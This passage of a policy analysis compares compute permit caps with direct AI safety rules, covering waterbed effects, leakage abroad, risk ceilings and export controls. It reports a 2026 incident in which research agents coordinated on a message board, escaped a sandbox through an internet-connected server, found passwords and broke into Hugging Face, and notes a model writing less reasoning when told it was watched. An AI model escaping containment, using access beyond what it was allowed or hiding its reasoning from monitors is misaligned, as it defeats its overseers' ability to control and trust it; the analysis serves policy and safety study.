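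A high enough permit price could plausibly have prevented the incident by making OpenAI drop the research model, since a prototype earns no revenue and a developer short of permits might cancel it before a commercial model. But OpenAI was using the prototype to develop persistence and teamwork between agents, which it presumably wanted for later products. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, running about 5% of the agents according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, and one of those agents ran code on a Hugging Face server.

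A limit on the size of each run would have had to be low enough to block GPT-5.6 Sol too. Blocking that model might have been worth it, but it would have been a drastic way to fix a leaky test environment.

Charging for the compute used to run models might have helped more. The agents behind the incident used unusually large amounts of reasoning, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among 198 (out of 898) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. If reasoning had cost more, OpenAI might have limited how much the agents could use on hopeless tasks. However, a higher price would also have discouraged monitoring, which uses compute too.

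OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during this test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. Training compute was the same in both cases, so a permit requirement based on it could not have reflected the difference.

### Rules that might have stopped it

A technical report from OpenAI shows that staff had several chances to intervene before the break-in.

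| Date in 2026 | What happened | Rule that might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | A duty to report signs of lost control |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to the message board, but they advised that stopping the test was unnecessary | A duty to stop unless the alert is false |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resumed after a two-day security clean-up | Outside approval before a restart |
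| 8–10 July | Agents reached the internet again and found Hugging Face passwords | Monitoring of the agents' reasoning |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | An immediate halt |

A duty to stop looks the most promising. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Such a rule could have stopped the test on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. But someone would still have had to classify the alert as severe, and the staff who saw it thought the test could continue.

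Monitoring might also have worked. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it didn't run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it improved the monitors after learning what to look for. An alert also does little good if nobody stops the test, as happened in June.

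Incident reporting might have brought in outsiders earlier. The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, including those involving internal models, as Fist, Khan and colleagues explain in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. By that deadline, a report of the June alert would have reached the government by 30 June, a week before the tests resumed. But the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand the message board's significance, so they might not have filed a report.

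A containment standard would have needed to require more than a tested sandbox (the isolated environment for the agents). OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents got out through unknown flaws in a software server that had its own internet connection. A rule against any connection to the internet, even through another machine, would have closed this route.

Mandatory tests before release would probably not have helped, because OpenAI didn't plan to release the research model and the harm happened during a test. A law that makes developers run more tests of dangerous abilities could increase the risk if it doesn't also require containment.

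After the incident, OpenAI reported that it had shut down the research model's family and locked away the weights by 23 July. On 29 July it shut down another version it had found still running. A regulator with the power to halt a model would therefore need developers to keep a reliable list of every copy.

### Four ways to slow developers down

Rules can also slow AI development directly. In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options, soon after more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a letter calling for pacing.

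The simplest direct safety requirement is a temporary pause. Companies would have to use all their compute to serve customers with existing models, which would leave none for training better ones.

The second option sets minimum shares, for example 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Because safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research, companies would have to publish the results and most of the code. A company that used its safety share for capability research would then be funding work that its rivals could use for free. However, researchers may avoid testing safety methods on their best systems if publication would reveal how those systems work. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it if the arrangement worked.

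Another approach limits which models companies may use for AI research, for example to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow companies most when AI was improving fastest. It would also delay when a model could sabotage the training of its successor. The AI Futures Project recommends using this limit or the minimum shares, but not both.

The last option is a ceiling on risk. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that each company causes an existential catastrophe in the coming period, and the government would set a maximum, such as 1% a month. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

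1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 42%.

Over 30 months the total risk would be about 60%, so a monthly ceiling allows more risk the longer the dangerous period lasts. AI Futures Project admits that 1% is enormous by aviation standards. It chose the figure to illustrate what the United States might achieve alone, starting from 75% without regulation.

To meet the ceiling, a company would present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. For the July test, the main claim would have been that the agents couldn't harm anyone outside OpenAI. That claim depended on three others, namely that the agents couldn't reach the internet, that they couldn't work together, and that staff would stop the test if the agents did either. An assessor might have missed the unknown software flaws, but by late June OpenAI had evidence against all three supporting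 claims. A regulator could require companies to stop when a safety case fails.

A risk ceiling gives companies a reason to take specific precautions as well as to delay. If a company catches a model trying to deceive its developers, the best response may be to withdraw that model, but a compute limit only requires the company to do less research overall. The AI Futures Project thinks a risk ceiling is the best of the four options if governments run it well, but also the hardest to run.

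The think tank IFP would wait for evidence of danger before slowing companies down. Regulators would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move resources into safety or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

### Trading the 15%

In November 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed a simpler limit, under which each company could use at most 15% of its compute for capability research. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI systems that improve AI) by about a year. They think this is "most likely insufficient" to prevent AI from taking control, and that governments should use the year to set up something more durable.

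A rough calculation gives a similar delay. In their example, an unregulated company uses 64% of its compute for capability research. If its total compute doubles every six months, a 15% share provides as much research compute as a 64% share did

6 × log₂(64/15) ≈ 12.6 months

earlier. The lag stays at about a year for as long as compute keeps doubling at that rate, because a fixed share of a growing total also grows.

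Suppose companies could trade their allowances. Alder has 1,000 units of compute, Birch has 600 and a third company, Cedar, has 400. Under a 15% cap on capability research, they may use 150, 90 and 60 units, or 300 in total. If Alder bought the other two allowances, it could use all 300 units, which is 30% of its own compute. The total would be the same, but Alder's lag would fall from about 12.6 months to 6.6. If the most advanced company sets the pace of AI progress, trading could eliminate nearly half of the delay.

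Birch and Cedar might refuse to sell permits, because selling would put them further behind. If they bought permits from Alder instead, the frontier would slow further, but the race would become closer.

A worse problem is that allowances grow with total compute. Suppose a cloud company with 5,000 units does no capability research and can join the market. It could sell 750 units, more than twice the three AI companies' combined allowances. Alder would need only 490 of these to return to 64%, so the cap wouldn't slow it at all. Even without the cloud company, every 100 units of new chips would create another 15 units of research rights to use or sell. The regulator could avoid this by issuing a fixed number of permits, but it would then have to decide how many.

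Trading also gives more companies a reason to mislabel their work. If Birch wants to use only 90 units for capability research, it gains nothing under a non-tradable cap by calling some of that work safety research. With trading, it can sell one more unit for each unit it relabels. Dean and Larsen estimate an accounting error of about 6%. Across the three companies' 2,000 units, that is 120 units, or 40% of the cap.

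A private market might break competition law. Holland & Knight warns that US courts could treat agreements between AI companies to slow development as illegal limits on output or innovation, and that existing exemptions offer only partial protection. Companies that sold each other the right to do research would probably be in an even weaker position, so the government would need to create any trading scheme.

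The regulator could limit the damage by letting each company use at most 20% of its compute for capability research after trading. Alder's lag would then be about 10 months. This cap would preserve most of the delay and some flexibility, but it would be a direct requirement, like a limit on the size of each run.

### What the economic models find

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compares rules like these in a model of one AI company. The company divides its compute between customers, capability research and safety research. The monthly hazard of catastrophe is

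[h(F) + k(F) × F′] × e^(−S),

where F is capability and F′ is how fast it rises. The first term, h(F), is the danger of having a model of that capability in use for a month. The second is the danger of moving to a stronger model. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of 0.69 in S halves the hazard. Slowing down gives researchers time to build S, but the company also spends longer with each dangerous model.

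The model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at almost everything. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures are judgements from the AI Futures Project. Gan also cites much lower estimates of the risk, including medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers. The probabilities below therefore depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts.

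A regulator may want to promise both a ceiling on risk and a limit on delay. Suppose it can afford a 12-month delay before a foreign rival catches up, so development can take 30 months. Before any safety research, the final model's hazard is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it almost six times. If the company used all its compute for safety research, this would take at least

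17.2 / a months,

where a is the productivity of safety research and a = 1 is Gan's central assumption. If a is below about 0.57, the work can't finish within 30 months, and no rule can keep both promises. Nobody has measured a.

The company can keep both promises under one policy if a is at least 0.69. It spends a year using all its compute for safety research, then follows its original development plan a year late. Its total compute has quadrupled in the meantime, so it needs only an eighth of its compute for capability research instead of half, and can put the rest into safety. At a = 0.69, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service and get nothing for the first two and a half years.

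Gan also tests the rules under ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works. In the table, a minus sign means the chance of catastrophe falls.

| Rule | Change in the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety research | −15 to −71 |
| Pause, with the freed compute going to safety research | −21 to −68 |
| Ceiling on monthly hazard | +24 to −74 |
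| Only older models for AI research | +12 to −36 |

Minimum shares and a pause with safety research do best across the ten cases because they move compute into safety early. A risk ceiling and a limit to older models can backfire because they mostly cause delay near the end, when the company is already running very dangerous models. If safety research achieves nothing, even minimum shares raise the risk, by 5 points in the main scenario.

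*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, also by Gan, examines where the compute for safety research should come from. Taking it from customers, mostly early on, lowers the modeled chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk starts lower. At the level of lost service Gan mainly considers, the resulting risk is within one percentage point of that under the best rule tested that also cuts capability research. In the model, a direct rule can therefore cut the risk by about a third without reducing or delaying capability research. A cap on training compute can't do this because it doesn't require companies to do any safety research.

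These simplified models assume that the company obeys every rule, its rivals don't react, its total compute grows at the same rate whatever the rule, and assessors can measure hazard perfectly. The comparisons between rules are more useful than the probabilities, but both depend on these assumptions.

### One instrument for each target

Tinbergen (1952), in *On the Theory of Economic Policy*, showed that a government generally needs at least as many independent policy instruments as it has targets. Suppose total danger is

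total compute × hazard per unit,

and a regulator wants to hold compute at 1,000 units and halve the hazard per unit. A cap of 1,000 permits achieves the first target. The permit price then settles wherever companies want exactly 1,000 units, and the regulator can't change it without changing the cap. Only by luck would that price also make companies halve the hazard. A security standard gives the regulator a second instrument.

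Christoph's risk multipliers are also a second instrument, because the regulator can choose how much to reward safety separately from the number of permits. But a multiplier combines many kinds of safety into one number. Suppose good containment, secure weights, thorough testing and a reliable way to stop a model each lower the multiplier by 0.1. A company could skip containment, do the other three and still earn most of the discount. Separate requirements set a minimum for each kind of safety.

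Tinbergen's rule allows instruments other than direct orders. A government could tax poor containment, for example, if it had a way to measure it. A compute cap can also help with several targets, since a slower pace gives companies more time to improve security, but it can't reliably achieve all of them by itself.

### The waterbed effect

When a cap already limits the total, the effect of a direct rule can be partly cancelled out. If the rule makes one company use less, that company needs fewer permits, and others can buy the spare ones and use more. Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down in one place raises the surface somewhere else. It became a major issue in Europe, where a country could close a coal plant and its unused carbon permits would let a plant abroad emit more.

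Labs A and B from the earlier example share 160 permits. With competitive trading, A uses 70 units of compute and B uses 90. Suppose each unit is twice as dangerous at B as at A. Total danger is then 70 + 2 × 90 = 250. The regulator can respond in several ways.

| Policy | A's compute | B's compute | Permit price, $ million | Total danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading only | 70 | 90 | 30 | 250 |
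| B may use at most 80 | 80 | 80 | 20 | 240 |
| B may use at most 80, and the regulator cancels 10 permits | 70 | 80 | 30 | 230 |
| B must halve its danger per unit | 70 | 90 | 30 | 160 |

When the regulator limits B to 80 units, the permit price falls and A uses the 10 permits that B no longer needs. This eliminates half of the safety gain. If A's compute were the more dangerous, the same limit would raise total danger from 230 to 240.

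A price floor can prevent the waterbed effect. If the regulator auctions the permits and refuses to sell below $30 million, A still buys only 70, and 10 remain unsold. The floor is harder to apply when companies get permits for free. If A and B start with 80 each, A has 10 it would like to sell but no buyer, so it uses them. To stop this, the regulator would have to buy the 10 permits for $300 million. The waterbed effect also disappears if companies already have more permits than they want, because spare permits then have no value.

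Cancelling permits also works. *New EU ETS Phase 4 rules temporarily puncture waterbed* (Perino, 2018) explains how a reform did this in Europe. Each year the EU holds back permits equal to 24% of the surplus, and it later cancels many of them. If a closed coal plant adds 100 permits to the surplus, roughly 76 remain after one year and 33 after four. The effect is temporary because the EU stops withholding permits when the surplus falls below a threshold. A compute regulator could also cancel a fraction of unused permits every year.

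The last row of the table matters most for AI. If B has to secure its model weights but can train as much as before, it still needs its 90 permits, and A gets no extra ones. Rules on containment, incident reporting and the power to halt a model mostly work like this. A rule that makes each unit of compute more expensive may have a small waterbed effect. For example, if the security rule costs B $4 million per unit, B uses 89 units and A uses 71. Total danger is still 160, because B's compute is now no more dangerous than A's.

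Risk multipliers bring back the waterbed effect unless the regulator issues fewer permits. A security rule that lowers B's multiplier also frees permits for B to sell.

### Where direct rules go wrong

Direct rules, especially risk ceilings, rely on people's judgement. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.5%, 1% and 3%. Their average is 1.5%, so the company fails a 1% limit. If the government gives the third assessor a weight of only 10% and splits the rest equally between the other two, the average is just under 1% and the company passes. This can happen without anyone lying, and it would be hard to prove that the new weights are wrong.

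AI Futures Project expects companies to put pressure on assessors and says it is difficult to build an institution that can resist it. OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face incident but asked them to look only at 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That excluded the warning signs in May and June. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They learned a lot, but a regulator shouldn't let a company choose which weeks an investigation covers.

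Competition adds to the pressure to relax safety requirements. Rodriguez points out that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework let it relax its own if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. A legal requirement would help because it would apply to both companies.

Politicians could misuse these powers. A president could pressure assessors to fail a company that had criticised him, or to pass one whose owner had donated to his campaign. The AI Futures Project thinks compute limits are safer in this respect, because they apply to every company equally and violations are easier to prove. Fist and colleagues also want to avoid a new regulator that could concentrate power in a few companies. But in a permit market, a government that gives permits away can still favour particular companies, though auctioning them reduces this risk.

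Direct rules can also be slow to change. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigations into the root causes of serious incidents but accepts that a full one could take weeks or months. Models may change a lot in that time. A rule requiring companies to monitor models' written reasoning would make sense after July 2026, but Rodriguez reports that Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. If later models do the same, companies could follow the rule and learn very little.

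These problems are worst for rules that need a precise estimate of risk, such as risk multipliers. An auditor can check fairly easily whether a company stopped a test within 30 minutes of an alert, so an inexperienced regulator should probably start with such rules. The AI Futures Project similarly suggests trying out a safety share of 5% to 20% now, while the government trains auditors.

A compute cap could serve as a backstop if assessors make mistakes. If they wrongly approve a dangerous developer, a limit on the size of each training run still restricts what that developer can train next. A cap on the industry's total compute does this less well, because the developer can buy more permits.

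## Leakage to less-regulated jurisdictions

Under the cap in the earlier example, labs A and B use 40 fewer units of training compute than they would without it. If developers in other countries respond by using 10 more, the world has cut only 30. Leakage is the part of a reduction in one jurisdiction that reappears as an increase elsewhere. The leakage rate is

L = increase abroad / reduction at home,

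which is 10/40, or 25%, in this case.

A safety regulator cares more about danger than about units of compute. Suppose each unit abroad carries k times the hazard of a unit at home, perhaps because developers there test less or guard their model weights badly. The share of the safety gain that leaks away is then

L × k.

The effect of leakage depends on k, the risk per unit of compute abroad divided by the risk per unit at home. With 25% leakage, the cap loses 75% of its safety gain if k is 3 and all of it if k is 4. If k is above 4, the cap increases total risk. If developers abroad are more careful than those at home, k is below 1 and the cap loses less than 25% of its safety gain.

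How much of the safety gain leakage undoes also depends on how large the foreign developer's run already is. Suppose again that hazard rises with the square of a run's size, and that a 100-unit run has a 10% chance of causing serious harm. If A and B each cut a run from 100 units to 80, each run's hazard falls from 10% to 6.4%, a combined reduction of 7.2 percentage points. A foreign developer that expands its run from 100 units to 110 adds 2.1 points and undoes 29% of that reduction, while one that expands from 50 units to 60 adds 1.1 points and undoes 15%.

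### How danger moves abroad

A developer can avoid a cap by training in a country that doesn't have one. Choosing a location for its weaker rules is called regulatory arbitrage. A company can do this without moving its staff by renting chips in a foreign data centre. If lab A did all its training abroad, it could go back to 100 units. Lab B would then have no competition for the 160 permits at home, so it could go back to 100 too. The worldwide total would return to 200 units, the same as without the cap.

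A cap can also make chips cheaper for everyone else. If developers at home buy fewer chips, the price falls, so chipmakers produce less and foreign developers buy more. Let f be the extra compute that foreign buyers take for each dollar the price falls, and s the compute that chipmakers stop producing. The price falls until these two responses add up to the whole cut, so leakage through the chip market is

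f / (f + s).

If s is three times f, leakage is 25%. When A and B give up 40 units, chipmakers produce 30 fewer and the other 10 go abroad. In the short run, s may be close to zero because chipmakers have already built their factories, so almost all the freed chips would go to someone else. But a cap that covers only training would free fewer chips, because A and B could keep theirs to serve customers.

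If A and B slow down, customers, investors and researchers may move to whichever foreign company has the best model. Foreign rivals can benefit in this way even if they use no extra compute, so the leakage rate does not measure this shift.

Slowing the leading country can also slow its rivals. AI Futures Project points out that if American developers slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms and models to steal. It says American companies are far from being able to keep out a foreign intelligence service, so if they race to superhuman AI, China could steal it almost immediately. Slowing down while rushing to improve security could therefore leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most. China might also choose to slow down. These effects could make total leakage negative, but nobody has measured them.

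### What carbon markets show

The most worrying evidence about leakage comes from California, which began a carbon market for large industrial plants in 2013. *Real Effects of Climate Policy* (Bartram, Hou and Kim, 2021) followed 2,806 American plants belonging to 511 listed firms from 2010 to 2015. After the market began, firms that struggled to raise money cut emissions at their Californian plants by 33% relative to their plants in other states. Their plants in other states increased emissions by 29% relative to plants owned by firms with no Californian plants. These firms' total emissions rose by as much as 21%, so emissions rose more elsewhere than they fell in California, a leakage rate above 100%.

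Firms that could raise money easily did not significantly change their emissions in either place. The version published in 2022 reports the same pattern. The market therefore did not reduce either group's total emissions, although the study covers only listed firms and only the first three years.

The firms that shifted their emissions mostly moved production to similar plants with spare capacity, often in nearby or less regulated states. One oil company cut emissions at a large Californian refinery by 8% over three years but increased them by more than 10% at some of its largest refineries elsewhere, including in Louisiana and Texas.

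Bartram and colleagues explain this finding by arguing that a firm short of money can't pursue every profitable project, so it puts its resources wherever they earn the most. The big AI developers have raised enormous sums, but a developer that can't get all the chips it wants has to make the same choice, however rich it is. The finding is therefore less reassuring about them than it first appears.

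Leakage was less harmful in the north-eastern United States, where a group of states has run a carbon market for power plants, the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), since 2009. *Leakage in regional environmental policy* (2018) used detailed data on electricity generation and transmission, and found that the market reduced coal generation inside the region and increased gas generation around it. An earlier working paper by Fell and Maniloff, *Beneficial Leakage* (2015), roughly estimated that a quarter of the apparent reduction in emissions had leaked. But the outside plants were cleaner than the ones they replaced, so the shift in generation cut total emissions by a further 1%.

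RGGI's own monitoring found that emissions from outside plants serving the region were 4.6% lower in 2015–17 than in 2006–08. This doesn't rule out leakage, because those emissions might have fallen further without the market.

The north-eastern result shows why k matters as much as the leakage rate. A compute cap could make the world safer if it moved training from Alder, which guards its weights badly, to a careful developer abroad, but a regulator has no particular reason to expect this. Gas plants near the region were cleaner for reasons unrelated to the market, whereas a developer that moves to avoid a safety rule is probably less careful than average.

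Researchers have found much less leakage from the European Union's carbon market. In *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2022) tracked where 1,122 companies, 261 of them covered by the market, produced their emissions from 2007 to 2014. They found no evidence that companies had moved emissions out of Europe, even when they looked only at energy-intensive companies or at countries with lax climate policies. They conclude that modest differences in carbon prices don't cause leakage. Permits were cheap for most of that period, so the study doesn't show what a high price would do. Some evidence also suggests that European multinationals facing higher carbon prices increased emissions at their African subsidiaries.

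The Californian and European results may differ because it is easier to move production to another American state than to another continent. A training run is even easier to move, because a developer can send the job over a network to any data centre with enough suitable chips. A state-level permit market would be especially easy to escape, since a Californian developer could train in Texas.

### Why a compute cap may leak more than a carbon price

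In *Carbon leakage in AI-driven data center growth?*, a study for the German Environment Agency, Schmid, Coroamă and colleagues (2025) examined whether carbon prices will drive AI data centres abroad. They expect only limited relocation for now, because AI companies are competing for market share and care more about getting computing capacity quickly than cheaply. These companies can also pass higher costs on to customers. But the study relies partly on expert judgement, because nobody had yet measured leakage from data centres.

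Carbon costs are also small compared with other cost differences between countries. Schmid and colleagues estimate that the rise in European permit prices between 2018 and 2021 cost German data centres about €220 million in 2022, or 11% of their electricity bill. At average American industrial prices, the same data centres would have paid about €1.25 billion less for electricity, nearly six times that amount. Electricity is at most a third of the cost of owning and running a data centre. One expert told them that companies renting space in shared data centres didn't leave Europe in large numbers when electricity prices there jumped in 2022 and 2023.

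Compute permits could raise a developer's costs far more than higher electricity prices would. Schmid and colleagues cite an estimate that energy made up 6% of the cost of developing GPT-4, so an 11% rise in electricity prices would have added about 0.7% to that cost. If a $1 billion training run needed 100 permits at $2 million each, the permits would add 20%, about 30 times as much.

A binding cap also affects developers differently from a higher price. A developer that cares mainly about speed will pay a carbon price rather than relocate, but if it can't get enough permits for its next training run, paying more to train elsewhere may be the only way to avoid a delay. Passing costs on to customers doesn't help a company that isn't allowed to train the model. Local bans on new data centres are probably a better guide to the effects of a tight compute cap than a carbon price is, and Schmid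 and colleagues think that such bans, which places including Ireland, Singapore and the Netherlands have imposed, may push construction elsewhere.

Developers can move training abroad only if there is computing capacity there, and new data centres take years to build. Most AI computing capacity is in the United States and China. A developer could move its training out of Europe by renting American chips, so a European cap on training would probably leak a lot. An American cap would leak more slowly until other countries had enough capacity. Schmid and colleagues warn that carbon leakage could increase if overcapacity develops in data centres that run on dirty electricity. Spare capacity in countries without a compute cap would create a similar risk of leakage from countries with one.

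### Rules that bring data centres in

Some regulations attract data centres. Many countries restrict companies from sending personal data abroad, which gives those companies a reason to process it locally. *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta, 2026) covers data-centre openings in 158 countries, 71 of which had adopted rules at least as strict as the EU's data protection law by the end of 2024.

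In most countries, stricter rules had no measurable effect on data-centre openings. In countries whose industries mostly sell to consumers, openings rose by about a third, with larger increases where electricity was cheap. Kässi and Lehdonvirta estimate that those countries would have about 22% fewer data-centre sites without the rules.

Countries that tighten their data rules might also subsidise data centres, which would make the rules look more effective than they were. Kässi and Lehdonvirta checked this by looking at cryptocurrency mines, which benefit from many of the same industrial policies but don't process personal data. Stricter data rules had no effect on the mines. Data centre openings also hadn't been rising unusually fast before the rules changed. However, the results are averages across very different countries, and they are based on the number of buildings rather than computing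 power.

A data rule can keep the computing for serving models in a country, because companies need that country's customers and have to process their data where the law allows. Training a frontier model doesn't depend on any one country's customers in the same way, so developers don't have this reason to stay in a country that requires compute permits.

### Training rules and product rules

Regulators can limit leakage by attaching a duty to the finished model. Schmid and colleagues don't expect the EU AI Act to push computing abroad, because it covers every AI system put into service in the EU, wherever the developer trained it.

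A developer can escape the EU AI Act by giving up the European market, but it would lose the profit it makes there. A developer that earns $2 billion a year in profit from European customers will spend up to that much each year on compliance to keep them. A report for the European Commission, cited by Schmid and colleagues, estimated that complying with the Act would cost the global AI industry €1.6 billion to €3.3 billion in 2025. Large developers would therefore probably comply. A small country with the same rules would have much less leverage.

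A rule that covers only models sold in a jurisdiction misses models that developers never sell there. The research model responsible for most of the Hugging Face break-in was for internal use, so a European sales rule wouldn't have covered it while OpenAI was testing it in another country. A developer could also train a dangerous model abroad and sell it only to customers there. If that model caused a pandemic, it would endanger Europeans even though the model was never sold in Europe.

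| What the rule applies to | How a developer can avoid it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training in the country | Train abroad | All foreign training |
| Companies based in the country | Move the company, or let a foreign partner do the training | Foreign rivals |
| Models sold in the country | Leave the market | Internal models and models sold elsewhere |

A government could apply direct safety requirements in all three ways. It could require home companies to secure their weights wherever they store them, and require foreign companies to pass tests before they sell to its citizens. It could also require a company to hold permits for all its training worldwide. But A's foreign rivals would still need no permits for models they didn't sell in the regulating country, which would give investors a reason to fund those rivals instead.

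Countries that write rules separately also create inconsistent rules. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, argues that governments and companies will have to trade off the risk of arbitrage against the risk of fragmentation. For example, if five countries counted training compute differently, a developer might need five sets of records for the same run.

### Border adjustments and free permits

The EU's border adjustment charges importers of steel, cement and some other goods for the carbon emitted in making them, so that foreign producers don't gain from weaker rules in their own countries. Schmid and colleagues note that it excludes services, including AI and data-centre services.

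A compute scheme could require foreign developers to surrender one permit for each unit of compute used to train a model they want to sell in the regulated jurisdiction. If a model took 100 units to train and permits cost $2 million each, a foreign developer would pay $200 million, the same as a domestic one. Moving the training run abroad would therefore save nothing on permits for that model.

Models are harder to charge for than steel, because each tonne of steel goes to one buyer, while a developer can sell the same model in every country. If five countries each demanded permits for the whole training run, the developer would pay five times. Each country could instead charge in proportion to its share of the revenue, so for a run that used 100 units of compute, a country that provided 20% of the revenue would demand 20 permits. But if no other country had a scheme, the other 80 units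 would need no permits.

The regulator also has to decide where the importer's permits come from. If they come out of the domestic cap, each imported model leaves less compute for A and B. If the regulator issues extra permits for imports, foreign developers pay the permit price but face no cap on their total compute.

A developer could also train two models, selling a small one with permits in the regulated country and keeping a much larger one for itself and for customers elsewhere. Electricity companies could do something similar in California by sending existing clean power there and coal power to other states, which makes emissions appear to fall without changing what anyone generates. Inspectors would also struggle to check how much compute a foreign company had used. If a foreign company published a model's weights for free, there would be no sale to charge for.

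Free permits are easier to administer. Schmid and colleagues report that free permits help explain why early studies found so little leakage from the European market. In the two-lab example, the scheme costs lab A $2,550 million if permits are auctioned, counting both the permits and the cuts in compute. A could save that amount, less the cost of moving, by going abroad. If A receives 80 free permits, the scheme costs it only $150 million, so it has much less reason to leave.

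This works only if A loses its free permits when it leaves. If A could keep all 80 and sell them at $30 million each, it would make $2,400 million and avoid the $150 million cost, so leaving would again be worth $2,550 million. The regulator therefore has to make free permits depend on training at home.

Even then, free permits don't restore the 40 units that the cap removes. A and B may stay, but foreign developers can still buy the chips that A and B gave up and take on the customers they can't satisfy. Free permits discourage companies from leaving because of cost, but most of the danger from AI leakage could come from foreign rivals that were never in the scheme.

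### A rival that keeps racing

AI Futures Project estimates that American developers are about four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones. If the Americans stopped completely, it thinks China would take about a year to catch up, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. It concludes that the United States could slow down alone for about a year at most.

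Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, explains why catching up could take longer than the original lead. Let a be the speed of the follower's own research, and G the gap in capability when the leader stops. Each month, the follower also copies a fraction δ of the remaining gap. At a constant research speed, it catches up after

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months.

Copying slows down as there is less left to copy. If the leader pauses, a follower that starts six months behind needs about 12 months to catch up when copying provides 80% of its initial progress. A follower that copies nothing needs only six months, because the pause doesn't slow it down.

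Gan used the AI Futures Project's estimate to set up the model, so the 12-month figure isn't independent support for the project. Working backwards from that estimate, Gan finds that copying has to provide 58% of China's initial progress if the lead is eight months, and 94% if it is four. These shares could be tested, but so far they come only from the model.

A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead indefinitely if it progresses at least as fast as the follower could through its own research. In Gan's main case, this takes only about 0.9% of the leader's compute because the follower does so little of its own research. The 15% limit that Dean and Larsen propose would be more than enough. But the lead would shrink, leaving less time to react if the follower sped up.

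Gan also tests how the global risk of catastrophe changes when the leader adopts some of the direct rules described earlier and the follower keeps racing. As before, the leading country alone has a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. In the middle column, the danger everywhere ends once one country reaches AI that beats top experts, perhaps because that country can then defend against the other's AI. In the right-hand column, the slower country remains dangerous until it reaches that level too.

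| Rule in the leading country | Global risk if the first to arrive ends the danger | Global risk if the other country carries on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Safety research raised to 25%, taken from customers | 57% | 99% |
| Only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |
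| Ceiling on monthly risk | 97% | 99% |

The bottom two rules reduce the risk in the leading country if it has no rival, but if it has one, they increase the global risk (middle column). The delay they impose comes late, so the follower catches up and both countries have very dangerous models at the same time. Under the risk ceiling, the follower accounts for 47 percentage points of the global risk, up from 13.

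Gan doesn't model a fixed cap on training compute. Such a cap would restrict developers more each year, as they acquired chips they couldn't use for training, so much of the delay would probably come late. If so, the cap could have the same problem as the risk ceiling.

If the leader takes compute for safety research from the compute that serves its customers, its capability research doesn't slow, so the follower doesn't catch up any faster. Requiring the leader to secure its model weights shouldn't slow that research much either, and could slow the follower by leaving it less to steal. These direct rules cause less leakage than a compute cap because they don't work by slowing the leader.

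In the right-hand column, even the best policy confined to one country leaves an 86% risk, because the follower's own models remain dangerous. All these figures depend on untested assumptions, including that the follower does half as much for safety as the leader and never changes its plans.

### Chip export controls

A government that caps training at home can use export controls to try to keep the freed chips from foreign rivals. In the earlier formula, leakage through the chip market is 25% when s is 3 and f is 1. If export controls halved f, the foreign response, leakage would fall to 0.5/3.5, or about 14%. Controls would also make it harder for A and B to move their own training to countries that can't get chips.

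Gan compares some rough versions of this policy. A hardware limit that halved the growth of the follower's research capacity would lengthen the time it needs to catch up with a stopped leader from 12 months to 13.3. One that slowed the follower's own research by 25% from the start would lengthen it to 13.5 months. Halving the rate at which the follower copies from the leader would lengthen it more, to 14.9 months. If the leader used the extra time to pause for longer, the global risk in the main version of the model would fall from 29% to 24% with either hardware limit, and to 18% with less copying.

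This doesn't prove that security is a better investment than export controls, because halving the copying rate might be much harder than slowing the growth of foreign computing power. In the model, cutting either by the same small percentage has about the same effect, with a 10% cut adding about 0.6 months. A government would probably want both, because export controls do nothing to stop a rival from distilling a model that anyone can use over the internet, and better security doesn't stop the rival's own research.

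Export controls may also encourage other countries to build their own chip industries. Gan's model leaves this out. A control that slows a rival for two years and then leaves it with an independent supply of chips could make a later international cap harder to enforce.

### An agreement between rivals

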